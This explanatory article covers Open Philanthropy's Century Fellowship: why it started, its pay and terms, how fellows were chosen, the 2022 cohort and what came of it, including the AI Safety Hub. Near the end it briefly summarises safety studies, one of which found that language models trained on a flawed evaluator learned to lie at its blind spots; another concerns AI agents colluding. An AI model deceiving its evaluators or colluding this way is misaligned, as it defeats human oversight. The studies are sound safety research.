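# Open Philanthropy's Century Fellowship: design, fellows, closure and results

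## What was the Century Fellowship, and why did Open Philanthropy start it?

The Century Fellowship was a grant programme for people early in their careers who wanted to work on problems that could affect the long-term future. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation based in San Francisco, launched it in 2022 and stopped taking applications on 14 September 2023. Its web page, Coefficient Giving's *The Century Fellowship*, lists its main areas as biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and attracting more people to such work. The programme offered each fellow two years of support, with base funding starting at $100,000 a year, and did not require applicants to have a finished plan.

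Open Philanthropy began in 2011 as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It separated from GiveWell in 2017, according to *Open Philanthropy*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. It is now called Coefficient Giving. It said in a 2026 job advertisement, *Grantmakers & Senior Generalists, Global Catastrophic Risks*, that it had made more than $5 billion in grants since 2014.

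Open Philanthropy funded the fellowship from its longtermist budget. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a leading moral priority. In practice, longtermists focus on global catastrophic risks, such as an engineered pandemic or loss of control over advanced AI. Many longtermists came to the view through effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good and act on them. EA has student groups at many universities, and the fellowship's origins are closely connected to the organisers of those groups.

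### A shortage of people

In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022), Claire Zabel described a field with a good deal of money but too few people able to use it. Zabel led the four-person team that would soon start the fellowship. The team's job was to increase the number and ability of people working on longtermist projects. Funders call this work capacity building, community building, movement building or field-building. In Zabel's experience, most longtermist projects lacked people who both shared their aims and suited the work. Funding was also held up because grantmakers had too little time to direct it.

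The team's commitments had grown from about $17 million in 2019 to about $26 million in 2020 and about $60 million in 2021. When Zabel wrote in early 2022, the team had already committed more than $65 million for that year, partly because of a few unusually large grants. She warned against reading much into these totals. Even among grants that met the team's standard for funding, she thought the best tenth did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth.

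Zabel based her account of the shortage mainly on her own experience, the views of advisers, and research that the team had only partly published. Although jobs at EA organisations still drew many more applicants than there were places, according to the same update, she thought there were too few people of a particular kind that several employers wanted at once. A small, selective and well-paid fellowship makes more sense as a response to that shortage than to a general lack of applicants.

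As a result, the team shifted time from evaluating grants to running open programmes that individuals could apply to. Zabel had once spent much of her time asking whether a given grant was good enough to fund. By 2022 she knew the main grantees well, and the team's research suggested that they were bringing in promising people at a reasonable rate, so further evaluation was unlikely to change a decision. The team already had a call for outreach projects, grants for developing courses, early-career funding and an undergraduate scholarship, and Zabel said more programmes would follow.

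For these programmes, Zabel's team began to put what she called "time-effectiveness" ahead of cost-effectiveness. Because the field was short of labour, they gave priority to how much useful work a grant produced per hour spent by grantmakers and grantees, rather than per dollar. In her example, Open Philanthropy could fund 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives one-on-one career advice, or it could offer scholarships that make a useful career more affordable and require no advisers. She expected the scholarships to achieve less per dollar, but they might achieve more per hour.

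That ranking holds only while money is plentiful. Zabel said she would have preferred to use an exchange rate between hours and dollars, but had none she trusted. In early 2022 another large funder, the FTX Foundation's Future Fund, was also inviting applications. The fund collapsed with its parent company that November.

The update predates the fellowship and does not mention it, but the fit is fairly clear. A single decision could settle two years of a person's funding, with few conditions to monitor. Zabel also regretted having asked grantees for too much information, and not having pressed harder for promising bets with little evidence behind them. (When Open Philanthropy closed the programme in 2023, it too appealed to the efficient use of staff time.)

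### The gap that CEA left

The immediate prompt was a change at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports EA groups. CEA had been paying organisers, some of them full-time, at selected "focus universities" through its Campus Specialist programme. In April 2022 Rothman and Gledhill, in *CEA Groups Q4 '21 & Q1 '22 update* (2022), promised a separate post about these universities. In that post the head of the groups team announced that CEA was ending the programme and sending organisers who wanted pay to two new Open Philanthropy programmes.

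The University Organizer Fellowship was meant to replace most of what CEA had offered, and it was open to part-time and full-time organisers at any university. The Century Fellowship was partly for the strongest of the people who would otherwise have applied to be Campus Specialists. The two are easy to confuse because Open Philanthropy announced them together, but they paid very different groups of people. Between 2022 and April 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.9 million for members of the organiser programme, who mostly worked part-time. That total does not include any Century Fellowship funding.

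One of CEA's reasons was that its groups team had tried to serve new university groups, established university groups, and city and national groups all at once, and thought it had served the established university groups least well. In January 2022 it asked some full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate the help they had received. On average, they rated CEA's activities 4.2 out of 7 and other people's 5.1. CEA noted that dividing its own activities more finely may have lowered its average, and that some of those activities were for less experienced organisers. It also worried that by seeming to own the field it was discouraging others from trying things. Its reasons had little to do with doubts about paying organisers.

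According to the post, CEA had built the Campus Specialist scheme partly because group leaders said they wanted management and career stability before they would consider organising full-time. But the weekly remote management calls were less useful than it had hoped. The Century Fellowship kept the stability by offering two years' funding, and let fellows direct their own work.

### The case Open Philanthropy made

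Zabel and Asya Bergal, a member of her team, explained both programmes in August 2022 in *Announcing Open Phil's University Group Organizer and Century Fellowships*. The Century Fellowship aimed to help make community building a career that able people would choose. It also aimed to let promising people, whether or not they were organisers, explore and build towards ambitious projects without worrying about next year's income.

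In support of the first of these, Zabel pointed out that organisers have to learn difficult subjects well enough to lead discussions with very bright students, and also mentor and manage their peers, run large events and deal with personal disputes. They usually do this young, without a full-time manager, and often alongside a degree. People who are good at it tend to have other offers with more prestige and security. She thought better pay would be fair, and that longer-term support would attract suitable people and keep them.

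When a reader asked whether the fellowship was really for organisers, Bergal replied that it was for anyone working on the long-term future, though making community building a more viable career had been one of the original arguments for it. She did not know what the balance between organisers, researchers and founders of organisations would be. The first awards had gone to a mix of people, including several she found hard to classify.

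### What the survey evidence supports

Zabel's main evidence for the value of student groups was a survey in which people working on the projects that Open Philanthropy prioritised most highly in effect divided up the credit for being on their current path. Of the credit they gave to EA and EA-related sources, such as organisations and pieces of writing, 6–7% went to EA groups. Student groups received between two thirds and three quarters of that share, or roughly 4–5% of the EA-related total.

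Zabel also wrote that a fairly large fraction of these people gave a lot of credit to a group from their student days. Both statements can be true if groups mattered greatly to some respondents and hardly at all to others. Even 4–5% of the credit could still justify a large budget if the funder values each such career highly.

These figures are evidence that respondents remember student groups as having influenced their careers. They are much weaker evidence of counterfactual impact, the difference the groups actually made, because someone who credits a group might otherwise have found the same ideas a year later through a book or a friend. The respondents had all ended up in work the funder wanted, so the survey could not identify students whom a group had put off. The percentages also divide up only the credit given to EA-related sources, so they leave out parents, teachers and other influences.

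Evidence that groups have mattered also doesn't show that paying organisers more will make groups better. For that, Zabel relied on the observation that success varied substantially between universities, even among the top ones. She took this to mean that moderate differences in the quality of organisers have large effects. That is plausible, but universities also differ in their students, their location and how long they have had a group, and the post does not separate the effects of these differences from those of the organisers' ability.

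### A worked example about pay

Zabel was fairly confident that raising an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth it, other risks aside, if it made the university 5 percentage points more likely to end up with a very strong group rather than a median one. In her example, the median group might have less than half as many strong members.

She did not give the cost, but it is easy to estimate. Bergal said that most organiser grants covered 15 hours a week or less. Take 15 hours, and assume a working year of 30 weeks (the 30 weeks are an assumption made here, and do not come from Zabel). The extra pay is then

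$15 × 15 hours × 30 weeks = $6,750 a year.

The funder pays this whether or not the group improves, and gets the better group only one extra time in twenty. To break even, a very strong group must therefore be worth at least

$6,750 ÷ 0.05 = $135,000 a year

more than a median one. If the very strong group had ten strong members and the median group four, that would come to $22,500 for each additional member. A funder prepared to pay a single Century Fellow $100,000 a year might well accept that price, provided the extra members went on to do work they would not otherwise have done.

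The result depends heavily on the assumed 5-point improvement in the odds, for which Zabel offered no data. If the raise improved the odds by only 1 point, the required difference would be $675,000. If the group had three organisers on the same terms, and paying all of them more still improved the odds by only 5 points, it would be $405,000. Zabel did not claim to know that the effect was this large, and called the higher pay an experiment worth trying for a few years. Actual rates later settled nearer the bottom of her range. A later version of Open Philanthropy's organiser programme page gives $21–27 an hour for part-time undergraduates in the United States. The funder dropped those stipends in 2024.

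All of this concerns student organisers. The August post has no similar calculation for the Century Fellowship, which offered each fellow at least $200,000 in base funding over two years for work that could be almost anything.

### Risks the funder saw in advance

Zabel's first worry was that generous funding would attract people who did not share the funder's aims. She did not object to mercenary motives in principle ("we're funding work, not feelings"), but an organiser's results are hard to measure and the team had limited capacity to check them. Someone who cared mainly about the money might leave as soon as a better offer came, or quietly use the group for another purpose. She weighed this against the many anecdotes the team had heard of low pay discouraging promising people, some of whom had taken paths that seemed less valuable. She hoped that a larger team would catch most applicants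 who only pretended to share its goals.

Those anecdotes show that low pay does harm, but not whether it does more harm than attracting the wrong people. Either harm would be hard to detect afterwards because organisers' work is difficult to measure. The Century Fellowship involved larger sums and more freedom, so choosing the wrong person would have been a more serious mistake. But the team had far fewer people to choose and could look at each more closely.

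Zabel responded to the objection that the money could do more good elsewhere by saying that the team valued the resulting careers very highly and had estimated cost-effectiveness. She did not publish the estimates because they were rough and contained sensitive judgements about particular kinds of work, so outsiders had to take this part of the case largely on trust.

Bergal also expected the spending to look frivolous to some people. Her answer was to explain unconventional decisions openly rather than avoid them for fear of disapproval. Her team was new to this area and short of staff, and she admitted she had no great response to the worry that it would be slow or give too little support, beyond confidence that it would catch up. She added that the team's standards might be too high or too low. It might be turning away too many organisers because it overestimated the harm weak ones do,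 or it might be funding weak ones who drove better people away.

### Criticism in the Washington Post

Bad publicity came within a year, in July 2023, when Nitasha Tiku reported in the Washington Post on wealthy donors recruiting students at elite universities to work on the danger of "rogue AI". She cited critics who considered the AI safety movement unscientific and closer to a religion than to research. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, said the conversation had been "hijacked". Gebru and other AI ethicists argued that the movement drew attention away from harms already happening, such as racial bias in mortgage decisions. Paul Edwards, who helped teach a Stanford course on human extinction, objected that much of the movement's writing circulated on online forums and bypassed expert review.

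Tiku also described a "new university fellowship" for undergraduate leaders of student groups. A leader's yearly pay could reach $80,000, with another $14,500 towards health insurance, and the group itself could receive as much as $100,000 a year for its expenses. This was almost certainly the University Organizer Fellowship. Open Philanthropy's page for that programme listed full-time pay of $45,000–$80,000 for undergraduates in the United States, whereas the Century Fellowship started at $100,000 and generally excluded current undergraduates. The article may have combined the two programmes, however, because the organiser page listed common group budgets of $2,000–$40,000, while Open Philanthropy promised $100,000 on its Century Fellowship page to fellows supporting student groups. Both pages listed the health stipend as $14,050, not $14,500.

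An Open Philanthropy employee replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the $80,000 would go to a student taking a year out to organise full-time in an expensive city, and that most grants were far smaller. Nearly all groups had budgets well below $100,000, and one organiser's typical costs for food, books, software and an annual retreat came to about $7,500. The employee accepted Tiku's figure of nearly half a billion dollars for the funder's AI spending over eight years, if EA and existential risk work counted as partly about AI. But they said less than 5% of it had gone to student activities, which would be under $25 million.

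These corrections deal with the scale of the spending. The critics also complained that it distorted the priorities of donors and talented graduates. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, told the Post that algorithmic racism deserved a robust response, and that present harms and the feared future ones both arise when AI systems do not behave as their programmers intend. The forum reply made the same point and suggested that some safeguards might address both. But a shared technical cause does not settle how donors or graduates should divide their attention. The complaint applies to the Century Fellowship too, even if the $80,000 does not, because the fellowship was meant to make it easier for able young people to choose the problems that Open Philanthropy thought most important.

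## What did fellows receive, and how were they chosen?

Open Philanthropy tried to make that choice easier by giving fellows a large sum of money with few conditions on its use. The fellowship's final terms, from September 2023, are still on Coefficient Giving's website.

### The package

On top of the base funding, Open Philanthropy gave each fellow $10,000 a year for personal development and productivity. Of the yearly $14,050 health stipend for fellows in the United States, $10,000 was for the insurance itself and $4,050 was to cover tax on the stipend, which implies a tax rate of about 29%. For an American fellow on the minimum base, the fixed items come to

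$100,000 + $10,000 + $14,050 = $124,050 a year,

or $248,100 over two years. Travel to relevant conferences and workshops was extra. Fellows who supported university student groups automatically had a further $100,000 a year for the groups' expenses, and could ask for more.

Fellows who wanted to found a company or charity could also receive seed funding, including pay for up to five full-time-equivalent collaborators. The fellow set the collaborators' pay, subject to Open Philanthropy's approval. Five collaborators earning $100,000 each would cost $500,000 a year, about four times the fixed items in the fellow's own funding.

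Fellows also had access to legal and tax advice, help setting up new entities, and faster decisions on requests for more money if a project showed promise. Open Philanthropy offered introductions to other fellows and professionals, advice from funders and founders, and, where location and space allowed, at least a month in large shared offices with lunch and dinner. Major organisations working on the long-term future used the same offices. For someone just out of university, meeting a future employer there could easily have mattered more than the $10,000 productivity budget.

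### Fellows with a salary

Fellows could take a job, or stay in one they already had, but Open Philanthropy then only topped up their pay to $100,000:

fellowship funding = $100,000 − salary.

In Open Philanthropy's examples, a fellow earning $20,000 would receive $80,000, and a fellow earning $100,000 or more would receive nothing. It also withheld the health stipend if another employer provided insurance, and did not pay for collaborators when the fellow worked at an existing organisation. Some members of the first cohort had such jobs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort*. Multiplying the standard package by the number of fellows therefore does not give that cohort's total of $1,889,027.

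Below $100,000, each extra dollar of salary reduced the grant by a dollar. A fellow choosing between a $40,000 job at a small charity and a $70,000 job at a larger one would receive $100,000 either way, and so could choose based on the work itself. The small charity also benefited because it could employ the fellow for $40,000 while Open Philanthropy paid the other $60,000. This could be a sensible way to help a new organisation, but Open Philanthropy might be subsidising an employer it had never assessed.

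### Leaving early

Fellows who lost interest in the programme's goals could leave at any time. Open Philanthropy asked them to return

yearly funding × (months worked that year + 3) ÷ 12.

For a fellow on $100,000 who left after six months, this gives

$100,000 × (6 + 3) ÷ 12 = $75,000.

But Open Philanthropy then explained that it would pay fellows for three months after they left. A fellow who left after six months would therefore be paid for nine, or $75,000. So the formula must give the amount the fellow keeps, and the fellow returns $25,000. Taken literally, the rule would have required fellows who had worked longer to return more, and someone leaving after nine months would have had to return the whole $100,000. Fellows who left also kept that year's health and productivity money.

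The three months' pay reduced the money fellows lost by admitting they had changed their minds, but anyone who cared mainly about money would still do better to stay. A fellow who left after six months would receive $75,000 of base funding, while one who stayed the full two years without much interest in the work would collect $200,000. The rule worked only if fellows were honest about their motives, so Open Philanthropy had to judge those motives well at the start.

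### Who could apply

People from any country could apply. Fellows had to work full-time towards the programme's goals, which ruled out nearly all current undergraduates. Undergraduates could still apply if they expected to finish or leave their degree before starting. Open Philanthropy referred students who ran groups part-time to other funding. Graduate students could become fellows, but the fellowship did not pay their tuition.

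By September 2023 Open Philanthropy could not sponsor visas, but it may have offered some help with work permits in the fellowship's first year. In August 2022 a reader commented on Bergal and Zabel's announcement that the fellowship seemed to be one of very few options for independent longtermist researchers who wanted help with permission to work in the UK or the US. Bergal answered the reader's other question and did not correct this remark. The comment is weak evidence, since the reader was only reporting an impression.

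Open Philanthropy expected most fellows to be well placed to find a job or win other funding at the end of the two years. It was also willing to renew the fellowship for two more years if a fellow had done good work and would still benefit from it. With a renewal, the fixed items for an American fellow would total $496,200 over four years.

### Judging the person and not the plan

Open Philanthropy listed four criteria:

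- **Career stage:** applicants should be early in their careers or have recently changed direction, and stand to gain a lot from extra support and flexibility.
- **Commitment:** they should want to spend their careers on problems that affect the long-term future.
- **Aptitude:** they should show strong signs of the skills their intended work required, through past accomplishments or an exceptional application.
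- **Ambition:** they should hope to have a significant impact on the world and plan accordingly.

Open Philanthropy focused mainly on the candidate and less on the proposed activities. Its sample projects included developing a research agenda on technical problems in advanced deep learning models, running an international contest for tools that trace where someone engineered a biological agent, and starting a publishing company for books on important topics. It expected plans to change a lot and did not hold fellows to the ones in their applications. An applicant could simply write that they were interested in research on AI risk and list a few things they might look into.

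There is a good argument for judging applicants on aptitude rather than detailed plans. Aptitude should last longer than a 22-year-old's two-year plan, which is unlikely to last six months, and scoring the plan partly rewards skill at writing plans. But without a detailed plan to check, an assessor has to rely more on credentials, references and impressions. Commitment and ambition are especially hard to verify, and applicants who already knew how longtermists talk about their work probably found it easier to sound committed.

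Bergal was wary of ambition in student organisers. In the August 2022 announcement, she listed open-mindedness, concern for the truth and a good understanding of the group's subject among her most important criteria, but ambition only as "nice-to-have". She thought ambitious organisers with a weak grasp of the ideas could be riskier than less ambitious ones, because they might misrepresent those ideas to more people. The Century Fellowship's four criteria included ambition but did not explicitly mention concern for the truth. Its assessors may well have looked for it anyway, especially since Bergal was one of them.

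### From application to decision

Applicants first filled in a short form covering their academic background, relevant experience, references and a rough sketch of what they might do. Open Philanthropy screened these forms and then decided what else it needed from each remaining candidate, such as more information or an interview with a staff member. It aimed to answer within six weeks and promised a reply to everyone.

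Each application had a primary evaluator from Zabel's team. In August 2022, Bergal said the evaluators were herself, Zabel, Bastian Stern, Eli Rose and Kasey Shibayama. They often relied heavily on references and advisers, especially in fields they knew less well. The advisers might be other Open Philanthropy staff or people at organisations the team worked with closely. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive, approved Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants.

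Advisers would have helped five generalists to judge, for example, a biosecurity researcher. But applicants whom the advisers already knew, or whose referees they trusted, probably had an advantage over equally able strangers. Miranda Zhang had raised a similar concern in a March 2022 comment on Zabel's team update. She feared that grantmakers in such a small community would rely more and more on names and reputations, because that takes less work than investigating an unknown applicant. Zabel herself worried in the update that her team would come to favour grants with impressive numbers or credentials attached.

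The fellowship had a much higher bar than Bergal would generally apply to specific projects, but applicants who missed it could still receive money. The form asked applicants whether they would accept a separate grant for their project or plans, and Bergal said the team had already funded many people this way. By 2023 Open Philanthropy was also forwarding applications, where appropriate, to its career development and transition funding, the University Organizer Fellowship and its request for outreach proposals, though applicants often had to fill in another form. Many unsuccessful applicants therefore had a smaller or narrower Open Philanthropy grant as their alternative to a Century Fellowship. An estimate of the fellowship's counterfactual impact would need to compare fellows with these people, as well as with applicants who received nothing.

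Open Philanthropy called the Century Fellowship selective and chose few people for it. But it does not appear to have published the number of applications or an acceptance rate, so outsiders can't tell how selective it was. Bergal did report an offer rate for a different programme, the University Organizer Fellowship, which made offers to 47 of 78 organisers, about 60%.

### Compared with a grant for a specific activity

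The closest alternative was Open Philanthropy's career development and transition funding, which it had recently renamed from "early-career funding" to include older applicants. This funding paid for particular steps towards a career in reducing global catastrophic risks. Its example applicants included a software engineer who wanted to study for three months for information security certifications and a professor who wanted a year's sabbatical to explore AI safety.

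| | Century Fellowship | Career development and transition funding |
|---|---|---|
| Career stage | Early, or recently changed direction | Any |
| Purpose | Whatever the fellow thought most useful for the long-term future | A specific activity, such as a degree, an internship or self-study |
| Length | Two years, with possible renewal | As long as the activity |
| Tuition | Not covered | Covered |
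| Application | Short form with a rough sketch of plans | Proposal and personal statement of up to 500 words each, budget, CV and academic transcript |
| Other income | Salary reduced the grant | Applicants with equivalent funding might be turned down |

The last row reflects a difference in how carefully the two programmes checked whether applicants needed the money. Career development funding was for people who could not otherwise find enough support, or whose existing support had serious restrictions, such as heavy teaching duties during a PhD. The Century Fellowship had no comparable rule. It favoured people who would especially benefit, and its salary cap ruled out paying those who already earned $100,000, but someone who had turned down a well-paid job to apply would still receive the full amount.

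Applicants for career development funding also had to explain how the activity would lead to a useful career. They could be unsure of their plans, but Open Philanthropy wanted them to have thought the plans through critically and in reasonable detail. It accepted much vaguer plans for the Century Fellowship, even though the fellowship usually provided more money.

People with activity grants might also have to go back to the funder if their plans changed. Under Open Philanthropy's *Educational Scholarship Guidelines*, students who withdrew temporarily could have their grant period extended, but they had to request any extra money for a longer degree separately, and the request might be refused. A Century Fellow could drop a research project and start an organisation without a new application, unless the organisation needed its own funding.

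This freedom is most useful to people whose best project is not yet clear. Two years of pay also lets someone attempt work that would show no results after six months, or leave a secure job that they would not give up for a short grant. It also saves time for both applicants and the funder, because someone living on six-month grants would need to apply four times in two years.

In return, Open Philanthropy gave up three chances to reconsider. Its published terms placed no constraints on fellows as long as they were working towards the programme's goals, and mentioned no milestones or progress reports, though individual grant agreements may have been stricter. Open Philanthropy learned something about fellows' work when they asked for extra money or needed approval for collaborators' pay, but a fellow working alone might never need either.

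At the American rate, the fixed package cost $62,025 for six months and $186,075 for the remaining 18 months. With six-month grants, Open Philanthropy could save the $186,075 whenever it would not choose to fund a fellow's work again. As a rough estimate, the saving would average about $18,600 per fellow across the programme if this happened with one fellow in ten, and $62,025 if it happened with one in three.

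Both proportions are invented, and Open Philanthropy published nothing that would help to choose between them. In early 2022, when Zabel's team prioritized saving staff time over saving money, $18,600 per fellow might have seemed a fair price for avoiding three more rounds of applications. A price of $62,025 would have been harder to defend, unless the strongest fellows would have refused a shorter grant.

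## Who were the fellows, and what did they do next?

Open Philanthropy named eight people in the fellowship's 2022 cohort and published a short biography of each. Two had just graduated, one was on leave from an undergraduate degree, one was finishing a PhD and one had left a doctorate for a job. The last column of the table lists the work or plans described in each biography.

| Fellow | Background | Work or plans |
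|---|---|---|
| Ashley Lin | Co-founded the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship and 11-day programme for talented high school students; ran online cultural exchanges for over 1,000 students | Finding and training talented people around the world, especially in India and China |
| Hjalmar Wijk | MSc in computer science at Oxford; fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre on Long-Term Risk | Leading work on threat modelling at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities |
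| Isaac Dunn | Computer science degree; two years as a secondary school teacher; PhD in progress | Building the movement of people focused on humanity's future, after the PhD |
| Jack Ryan | Mathematics degree at Stanford, 2022 | Developing projects on risks from advanced AI |
| Joshua Clymer | On leave from a mathematics degree at Columbia | AI safety research with mentors |
| Julia Karbing | Philosophy, politics and economics degree at Oxford; ran Effective Altruism Oxford for a year | Starting the AI Safety Hub, an organisation to bring people into AI safety |
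| Kuhan Jeyapragasan | Co-founded and ran the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative; ran Stanford's EA group | University programmes on AI safety, existential risk and EA, at CEA in Cambridge, Massachusetts |
| Olivia Jimenez | Columbia graduate, 2022; ran its EA group; guest manager at Effective Altruism Funds | Field-building and broad strategy for AI safety |

### Mostly field-builders

Judging by their biographies, five of the eight fellows (Lin, Dunn, Karbing, Jeyapragasan and Jimenez) were mainly building the field, and Wijk, Ryan and Clymer were mainly working on AI risk itself. Open Philanthropy did not sort the fellows this way, and the two groups overlap. Jimenez also worked on strategy, for instance, and Lin thought about AI governance relating to China in her free time.

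The cohort had more field-builders than researchers, which fits the programme's origins in funding for student organisers. Karbing, Jeyapragasan and Jimenez had run the EA groups at Oxford, Stanford and Columbia. This mix makes the cohort harder to assess than a group of researchers with published papers, because field-builders succeed through other people, who may take years to find relevant work and may have been through several similar programmes on the way.

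The fellows' subjects varied less than their jobs. Seven of the eight biographies mention AI safety, AI governance or risks from AI, while Dunn's describes a more general plan to build the movement. None mentions biosecurity, although it was one of the programme's main areas. (Jeyapragasan's work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, may have touched on pandemics.) Without figures on applicants, it is impossible to tell whether few biologists applied or the assessors turned them down.

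Several fellows were also well connected before they applied. Besides the three who had run EA groups, Wijk had held fellowships at two research institutes in the field, and Lin had co-founded an organisation that Open Philanthropy funded. Six of the eight had links to Oxford, Stanford or Columbia. Grantmakers would be expected to pick such people if they relied on names and reputations, as Zhang had feared, but also if they chose fairly, because people who have already done this sort of work have the best evidence that they are good at it. Ryan and Clymer had shorter records in the field, so the assessors were at least willing to take some chances.

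### What the cohort cost

Open Philanthropy recommended $1,889,027 over two years for the 2022 cohort, a figure it updated in June 2023. This leaves out Lin, whose fellowship the Atlas Fellowship paid for. For the other seven, the average is

$1,889,027 ÷ 7 ≈ $269,900 each,

or about $135,000 a year. The whole sum was less than 3% of what Zabel's team had already committed for 2022 by the time of her update early that year.

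The average includes more than salary. It is about $21,800 above the $248,100 in fixed items for an American fellow on the minimum base, and Open Philanthropy gave no breakdown to explain the difference. Travel, a higher base or project money could have raised the average. One fellow receiving the automatic $100,000 a year for student group expenses would have added about $28,600 to it, if Open Philanthropy counted those expenses in the total.

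The salary cap would have lowered the average, and Wijk and Jeyapragasan both had posts at existing organisations. Any fellows outside the United States would also have lowered it, because they did not get the health stipend. If two of the seven had earned too much to receive anything, the remaining five would have averaged about $377,800. Neither salary is public, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the average is a poor guide to what any one fellow received.

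Leaving out Lin's funding may also understate what Open Philanthropy spent. Good Ventures lists a $5 million grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for Atlas's summer programme and scholarships, and Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship* (2023) lists another $2 million in general support from April 2023. Some of Open Philanthropy's money may therefore have reached Lin indirectly.

Open Philanthropy may well have selected later fellows. It wrote that it selected a small group each year, referred to the programme's "cohorts", and accepted applications for more than a year after the first awards. But the available record covers only the 2022 cohort, so $1,889,027 is a minimum for the whole programme.

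### Before and during the fellowship

Some of the most impressive achievements in the fellows' biographies came before the fellowship. Lin had already co-founded Atlas, and Jeyapragasan had run two organisations at Stanford. In the months before Open Philanthropy wrote Jimenez's biography, she had done outreach at technical universities, started a $25,000 research contest and run several workshops on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The biography is undated, so some of that work may have happened during the fellowship. The earlier work suggests that Open Philanthropy picked people who got things done, but that work was not a result of the fellowship.

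Wijk began a doctorate in computer science at Oxford and withdrew to work at METR. His biography gives no start date there, so he may have joined before, during or after the fellowship. He led the attempt to identify which AI capabilities pose the greatest risks, so that METR could design evaluations to rule them out. These are tests that a model would be expected to pass if it had the capabilities. Threat modelling comes first because even a well-designed test is little evidence of danger if the ability it measures is harmless.

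METR may also deserve more of the credit than the fellowship. Because of the salary cap, Wijk may have received little or no base funding from Open Philanthropy while he worked at METR. The fellowship might still have helped him by making it safer to leave a doctorate, or through the people he met.

Two years of secure pay could have made a bigger difference to Clymer and Ryan, whose plans were still open. Clymer was taking leave from university to work on keeping AI systems safe as they become more capable. Clymer planned to start with research under experienced mentors, learn more about the problem and then decide what to do next. Ryan had just graduated and was still looking for projects that would use his mathematics. Both biographies describe only intentions, so they can't show whether the fellowships succeeded.

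Dunn planned to begin after the PhD. Dunn had become interested in which global problems matter most while teaching for two years at a comprehensive school through the Teach First training programme. This is an unusual route into the field, but Open Philanthropy's criteria allowed for recent changes of direction like this.

### Karbing's AI Safety Hub

Karbing started the AI Safety Hub during her fellowship. It is easier to follow than the other fellows' work because it received its own grants and ran a programme that published papers. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the Hub, totalling $203,959, for its initial development and to hire several contractors for AI safety projects. A third grant of £37,359 (about $47,359) was for a programme that matched students with research mentors, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Hub Safety Labs*. The three grants totalled about $251,318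 and were probably separate from Karbing's fellowship money, since they went to the organisation.

The idea for the mentoring programme at least partly predated the Hub. In January 2022 some Oxford students founded a group for technical AI safety, and by that autumn they had run supervised research projects under the name "Labs". They reported in *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* that a project needed only about an hour a week from an expert supervisor, which mattered because few people in the field could mentor newcomers. The group used an AI Safety Hub email address, but its connection with Karbing's organisation is unclear.

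The Oxford group launched as part of an AI group rather than an EA one, and found that this drew a much larger technical audience than earlier EA events had. Its nine speaker events attracted between 24 and 73 people each, and 65 people signed up for its introductory course. At least two people who were new to both AI safety and EA when they came to its spring events went on to a machine learning bootcamp at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Zabel had hoped for something similar, suggesting in her announcement with Bergal that groups focused on a particular risk might reach people whom EA's philosophical arguments did not attract.

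#### The 2023 projects

The Hub ran its own Labs programme in summer 2023. Five teams of four or five people, 22 in all, spent 12 weeks on a research project, either part-time or full-time. Each team had a more senior researcher as its supervisor, and the Hub managed the projects. The aim was to write a paper in the style of a machine learning workshop or conference. The organisers described the results in *Five projects from AI Safety Hub Labs 2023* (2023):

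- **Deception:** One team trained language models using rewards from an evaluator that made systematic mistakes. The models learned to lie, and larger ones learned to aim their lies at the cases the evaluator got wrong. The team also tested whether the models accepted their own false statements, and found that they did not always do so.
- **Collusion:** Another team gave a formal definition of collusion between AI agents that learn from one another. It proposed three ways to reduce collusion in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, proved that they work, and then tested them on simple learning agents.
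- **Hidden knowledge:** A third team studied a method for detecting whether a statement is true from a language model's internal activity, without using labelled examples. It found a different training objective that gave similar results. But the team used labelled examples to set one part of the new version, which removed some of the original method's advantage.
- **Describing goals:** A fourth team compared 17 ways of specifying a task for an AI system and ranked them by the range of tasks each could express. The ranking covered only exact descriptions, so a method that could describe a task almost perfectly got no credit for it.
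- **Fine-tuning:** The last team found that models trained further with rewards relied more on features they could already pick out easily. Its largest model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and the team did not know whether the result would hold for much larger ones.

When the organisers wrote this account, workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted papers from three of the teams, and the other two papers were under review. By 2024, four of the five teams had had papers accepted, including at ICLR, another major conference, according to *Apply to LASR Labs* (2024). This is a good result for 12 weeks' work by people new to the field, though workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conferences.

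Karbing had the security of a Century Fellowship when she started the Hub, but the 22 participants were unpaid, which the organisers attributed to a lack of funding. If the £37,359 grant was for this round, it came to about £1,700 per participant, before the Hub's other costs. Some participants could work part-time, but the lack of pay probably kept out people without savings or other support.

#### From the Hub to LASR Labs

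In 2024 the programme became London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs. Participants now worked full-time in teams of four in a shared London office, with weekday meals and travel expenses covered. Its organisers reported that three people from the 2023 round were working at the UK AI Safety Institute and one was on OpenAI's team for evaluating dangerous capabilities. Several others were still working with their supervisors or doing AI safety research in PhD programmes.

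Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* records another grant to the programme, under its new name, of £230,010 (about $288,732). This brings the total for the Hub and LASR Labs to about $540,000. It is not clear what became of the Hub as an organisation, or how long Karbing was involved with the programme.

LASR Labs was still recruiting in 2026, for a 13-week round from January to April 2027. Each participant will receive £15,000 for living expenses, plus food, office space and flights. At that rate, stipends for the 22 people in the 2023 round would have cost £330,000, nearly nine times the Labs grant. *LASR Labs Winter 2027 applications are open* lists more ambitious publications, including three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025. Felix Hofstätter, who worked on the 2023 deception project, now supervises on the programme and works at Apollo, an AI safety research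 organisation.

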